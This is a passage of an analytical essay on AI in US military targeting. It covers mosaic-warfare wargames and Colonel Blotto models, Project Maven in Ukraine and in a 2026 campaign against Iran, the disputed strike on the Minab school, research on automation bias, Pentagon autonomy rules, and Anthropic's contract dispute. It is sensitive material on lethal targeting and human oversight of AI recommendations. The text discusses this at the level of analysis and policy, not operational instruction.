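Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app, which sends a passenger the nearest suitable car. Against the missile launcher, the software might assign one drone to watch the clearing, another to jam the crew's radio and an unmanned boat offshore to fire.

Splitting units up multiplies the ways to use them. Three aircraft that each carry a sensor, a commander and a weapon, and work alone, can form three kill chains. If the same parts become three sensors, three command posts and three weapons that all work together, they can form 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. CSBA scored the complexity of a force by the natural logarithm of the number of possible kill chains. In this example, the score rises from 1.1 to 3.3.

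Those extra combinations are supposed to confuse the enemy. Clark and colleagues expect cheap sensors to make forces almost impossible to hide, so they propose disrupting the enemy's orientation instead. An enemy commander might see every drone and boat without knowing which will attack or what they will target. The commander would have to prepare for many possible attacks, while the American side would keep more ways to respond if one failed. Clark calls this an "optionality advantage" in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*.

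But the figure of 27 is correct only if every sensor can pass data to every weapon, which JADC2 has yet to achieve. Clark and colleagues expect many links to fail in war. Militaries usually decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to match. Under the mosaic concept, commanders control whichever units they can still reach. If jamming cuts a headquarters off from half its drones, a junior officer who can still reach six of them takes over those six, and software does the planning that a staff would normally do.

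Two groups cut off from each other could still interfere with one another, although the software would try to predict what the other was doing. The benefit is that jamming no longer stops the force from fighting. Clark and colleagues accept that reviewing plans and rerunning the software could reduce the speed advantage.

### Three wargames

CSBA tested the concept in three wargames set around 2035. US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo in the first, confronted a regional power in the second, and attacked a network of radars and missiles in Kenya and Tanzania in the third. A traditional team planned much as US staffs do today. A mosaic team had forces of about equal total capability, and a simple stand-in for the planning software offered it three courses of action each turn.

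The mosaic team planned faster, and its planning times varied less. In the third game, it achieved its objectives in two phases, while the traditional team had not achieved them in the third. The mosaic team lost more units, but these were mostly small or unmanned, and the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much as those the traditional team lost. The lower cost of its losses probably owes more to its use of cheap units than to quick decisions.

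The games changed the forces and the planning method together, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Clark and colleagues concede that the traditional team might have planned faster with a tool for predicting results. In the third game, that team narrowed the gap in actions per turn without new software by trusting subordinate units to work out their own tactics. Its planning slowed again once losses mounted, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

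The mosaic team also had more people, which may have helped it plan more actions. Although the organizers sometimes adjusted the enemy's moves, CSBA had scripted them, so the games did not test whether a mosaic force would confuse an opposing commander. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using a live opponent in future games. They also assumed that engineers had already solved the main problems with supply, communications, planning software and autonomous vehicles.

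Players accepted most of the software's plans with little question. Some asked how an unfamiliar combination of units would operate, but the software's stand-in could not provide an explanation. Players relied on the score it gave each plan, although the score was not a true measure of the force's capability. Players who disliked all three plans could not write their own and had to change the tasks and try again. They therefore saved some of their time by skipping checks a real staff might have made on whether the plan would work.

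### Six pieces against two blocks

RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, used a type of mathematical game called Colonel Blotto to study the value of small units. In it, two sides secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and the side with more forces on a battlefield wins it.

Suppose two sides fight over three battlefields, each with a total strength of six. The first side has two blocks of three, and the second has six single pieces. The first side puts its blocks on two battlefields chosen at random. If the second side divides its pieces 4, 1 and 1, it wins two of the three battlefields two-thirds of the time. It has this advantage because it can divide the same strength in more ways, not because it moves faster.

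*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) found that this advantage shrinks as the forces grow, which makes sense because a side with a hundred blocks can also divide them finely among battlefields. The advantage persists at any size if the forces have several capabilities and the battlefields respond differently to them. The model is far simpler than a war, and Grana and colleagues recommend adding realistic kill chains and limited supplies of missiles and bombs.

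A force with these advantages still has to be affordable and quick to build. In *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021) ran a game in which players tried to acquire one under the Pentagon's existing rules and then with a more powerful central office. They concluded that the Pentagon could already field individual systems quickly, but mostly by making exceptions to its normal process, which would not work for a whole force. The central office made divisive choices easier, but it could also deliver new equipment faster than units could learn to use and maintain it.

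Parts of the concept have since appeared in other programs. GAO describes a series of Pentagon experiments focused on "Joint Kill Webs", in which sensors and weapons can combine in several ways. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare* page lists a March 2025 article that credits the Air Force with progress on kill webs but reports continuing problems. The DASH tools, which match weapons to targets and propose many courses of action, also resemble the mosaic planning software. These efforts mostly concern software and connections, but a mosaic force would also need large numbers of cheap units.

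### An old way of fighting

In 2020, Clark and colleagues used Project Maven as an example of what the Pentagon was doing wrong with AI. They wrote that it interpreted images faster and more accurately than human analysts but did not fundamentally change how the military gathered or used information. In their view, it made small improvements to a way of fighting that relied on precision weapons and networked sensors and that rivals had already learned to copy.

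This no longer describes the software accurately, since MSS now does much more than interpret images. Clark also complained that JADC2 had concentrated on connecting forces when commanders needed help composing plans. The functions listed in October 2024 partly address that complaint, since they include generating and selecting courses of action.

The criticism of how the Pentagon fights has held up better. In targeting, MSS mainly helps people find and destroy things, and officials describe its success in targets per day. A count of targets struck omits launchers that never fired because their crews could not tell where the next attack would come from, and a commander who hoped to win by confusing the enemy would want to count those too.

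## What has use in war shown about speed, error and human judgment?

Targets in exercises don't shoot back or hide among civilians. Since 2022 the US military has also used Maven in war, first to help Ukraine and then in its own campaign against Iran.

### Tanks in the snow

US European Command and the 18th Airborne Corps set up the targeting cell that helped Ukraine in 2022. The early models had trouble with snow and tanks. According to Bateman and Manson, the Americans then retrained them on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. A line of tanks on a road is unusually easy to find, so success there shows little about whether the models could find a single launcher under trees.

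According to Manson, sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon at it. That excludes the weapon's flight time, and "sometimes" doesn't specify how often this happened. Since the "points of interest" fell just short of the legal definition of a target, a Ukrainian still had to decide whether to fire. If that decision took seconds, the Ukrainian was presumably relying heavily on the American check.

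The Americans also used Maven for less urgent questions. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they used social media data to judge whether people in parts of Ukraine were losing the will to resist. The answers helped show where Ukraine could best send its limited troops and ammunition. This helped with what Boyd called orientation, and doing it a few seconds faster would hardly have mattered.

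### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing on 2 March that the American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

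CENTCOM then published running totals. Phillips (2026) reported the count at 72 hours, and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) reported it at ten days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026) give later figures. Lopez's *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (2026) gives figures for all 38 days before the April ceasefire.

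| Time of count | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | 1,700+ | 350 |
| 10 days | 5,000+ | 470 |
| 28 March (day 29) | 11,000+ | 315 |
| 1 April (day 33) | 12,300+ | 325 |
| Day 38 | 13,000+ | 140 |

The average over the whole period is about 340 a day. Every total is a rounded minimum, so the rates for short stretches are unreliable. If the true final count was 13,800, for example, the rate for the last stretch would be 300 a day instead of 140. But rounding cannot explain the drop of about two-thirds after the first day.

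The first day was unusual because the Americans had prepared for it, not because the software worked better that day. Caine called it the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these particular targets. Forces had spent 30 days moving into position, more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave, and ships and ground units fired long-range missiles. Much of that was hard to repeat the next day. A B-2 bomber, for example, needed 37 hours for the round trip from the United States.

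The rate recovered somewhat between the third and tenth days. By then the Americans had local air superiority, and Caine and other officials said aircraft were dropping shorter-range gravity bombs instead of expensive long-range missiles. By 28 March, CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000 targets and more than 11,000 combat flights. At one target per flight, striking 1,000 targets a day would have taken about 1,000 flights a day, but the average was about 380.

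CSIS nevertheless describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. Maven's involvement is well supported. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. CENTCOM has also said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. But supporting the tenfold figure would require a comparison with the same forces attacking the same country without the software, and nobody has published one. Manson, who did much of the reporting on Maven's role, told Hendrix that the thousand targets were not necessarily the result of AI.

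Maven's effect is likely to be clearer among what Caine called dynamic targets, which appear once aircraft are already in the air. He counted 4,000 of these, nearly a third of the total and an average of about 105 a day. The other 9,000 or so were already on a list when the aircraft took off, although some were probably added during the war. The public figures do not show how many were added, or how many dynamic targets the Americans saw but failed to reach in time.

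Israel separately flew hundreds of sorties against hundreds of targets in the first two days, Caine said, and an Israeli operation triggered the opening American strike. The American totals appear to leave out Israel's targets, but Israeli attacks must have made some of the American attacks easier.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Other counts go up to 175, and Iranian state media reported 182.

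Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the main finding to The Washington Post (2026), which reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The military believed the site was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An analyst had noted that it was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Decoder.

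Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings on the school strike in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

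Maven's role in the strike on an Iranian school is disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people had made the mistake. In September, Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, reported that "overreliance on artificial intelligence" had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeated Bloomberg's report under a headline that names AI as the only cause.

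Both accounts can be true. People may have labeled the school a naval base years ago, and officers in 2026 may have assumed that the system would have caught such a basic error. It is still not public whether Maven recommended the school for the first day's list, who reviewed the entry, or how long the review took.

A shortage of time is an odd explanation for this strike, because the school could not move and the planners had months. If checking one target against recent images and a public map takes half an hour, checking a thousand takes 500 hours, which 20 people working ten-hour days would finish in two and a half days. The Americans spent 30 days just moving their forces. Someone could have made that check without slowing the war, unless the people who would have done it had gone. The staffing cuts that Bloomberg reported may therefore matter as much as the software.

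O'Connor compares Minab with an incident in 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew who believed they were under threat. Faster and better identification might have saved that airliner, whereas at Minab greater speed could only have meant acting on an old mistake sooner. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

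AI could also help catch such errors. The Decoder mentions an automatic check of the target list against services such as Google Maps, which would send anything odd to a person for review. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Lawfare likewise blames the Pentagon's practices rather than the presence of AI in the kill chain.

### How much is approval worth?

Maven's defenders usually say that it takes over clerical work, leaving people more time to judge, and that a person still approves every strike. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Manson has also heard the argument that it could make commanders more accountable, since the system tags every piece of data and investigators can trace it afterwards. An investigation of Minab would be a good test of that argument.

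Critics reply that approval can become a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar case at a Washington hearing in September. In 2023 and 2024, Manson found that the developers of MSS counted six points in their decision loop that involved people. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

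Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, helps to show when each side is right. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a very reliable but imperfect aid for a simulated flight task and gave others none. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. The participants were students, so trained officers might do better, but the result matches the behavior of the wargame players who accepted their software's plans with little question.

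Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people trust it. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with and without advice. People with no background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. Because Maven's user base doubled in the first nine months of 2026, many of its users may have had just enough experience to trust it too much.

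A correct detection can still be followed by a bad decision. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the three men inside were farm laborers driving home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging what the vehicle was doing there.

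Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm, which is a fair challenge to officials who say it has. The rise in deaths in the headline is weaker evidence against the software, because more bombing, fighting in more crowded places or looser rules could also cause a rise. Hegseth told reporters on 2 March that American forces were fighting Iran under "maximum authorities" and with "no stupid rules of engagement".

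In a 2022 article, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguished prediction from judgment, a distinction that fits the Syrian case well. They treat AI as an easier way to make predictions, meaning that it fills in missing information from data. Making a decision also takes judgment, which means settling what matters and how bad each possible mistake would be. As prediction becomes easier, people use more of it, which makes the good data and human judgment needed alongside it more valuable.

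Suppose the software gives a 70 percent chance that a truck is a missile launcher and a 30 percent chance that it is a fuel tanker. A commander who thinks destroying a tanker is as bad as letting a launcher escape should fire if the chance of a launcher is above 50 percent. A commander who thinks destroying a tanker is ten times as bad should wait until that chance reaches 91 percent (10 ÷ 11). Both have the same prediction, and more computing power will not determine how they should weigh the two errors.

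Bad data seems to have caused the failure at Minab, and poor judgment the one in the Syrian strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons for a military to invest in both data and judgment. Its leaders decide whether to do so, and measuring success by the number of targets gives them no incentive to improve either.

### The rules and the dispute with Anthropic

Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often promise that there will always be one. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing and, for most fully autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again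 before use. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that "appropriate levels" was still the policy and that it implied something more like supervision.

Because the directive is about weapons, it largely omits software that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the strike. It sets no minimum for how long someone must look at a target or how many sources must confirm it. Manson wants the military to publish the review time and number of sources for its strikes. The share of recommendations that officers reject would also be useful, because a share of zero would mean either that the software is exceptionally accurate or that officers are not reviewing its recommendations.

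The Pentagon also disagreed over the word "appropriate" with Anthropic, whose Claude models provided the language-model functions of MSS. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

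Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by mid-2026. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply models for classified networks. Pentagon officials deny conducting mass domestic surveillance and say existing policy governs autonomous weapons.

The restriction on weapons was narrower than the public argument suggested. Anthropic had accepted the use of Claude in targeting and had applied, unsuccessfully, to join a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop a strike like the one on Minab if an officer approved it.

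### Did hitting more targets help?

On 2 March, Hegseth said the war aimed to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure it never had nuclear weapons. On 8 April, as a ceasefire began, he said the United States had achieved "every single objective". Caine reported that American forces had sunk more than 90 percent of Iran's regular fleet, destroyed about 80 percent of its air defenses and, with their partners, attacked about 90 percent of its weapons factories.

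The fighting resumed on 8 July. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources. In late November, O'Connor said Iran was now led by the son of the supreme leader killed on the first day, and was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz.

The strikes evidently did a lot of physical damage, and a count of targets is a reasonable measure for an aim such as sinking a navy. But they did not make Iran stop fighting or reopen the strait, and by July a faster targeting cell would mostly have run out of targets sooner. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused speed and scale with victory, and Manson cites a similar remark by the former defense secretary Jim Mattis that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. A slower campaign might have done no better, however,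 and the US could have lost more aircraft because Iran's air defenses would have kept working for longer.
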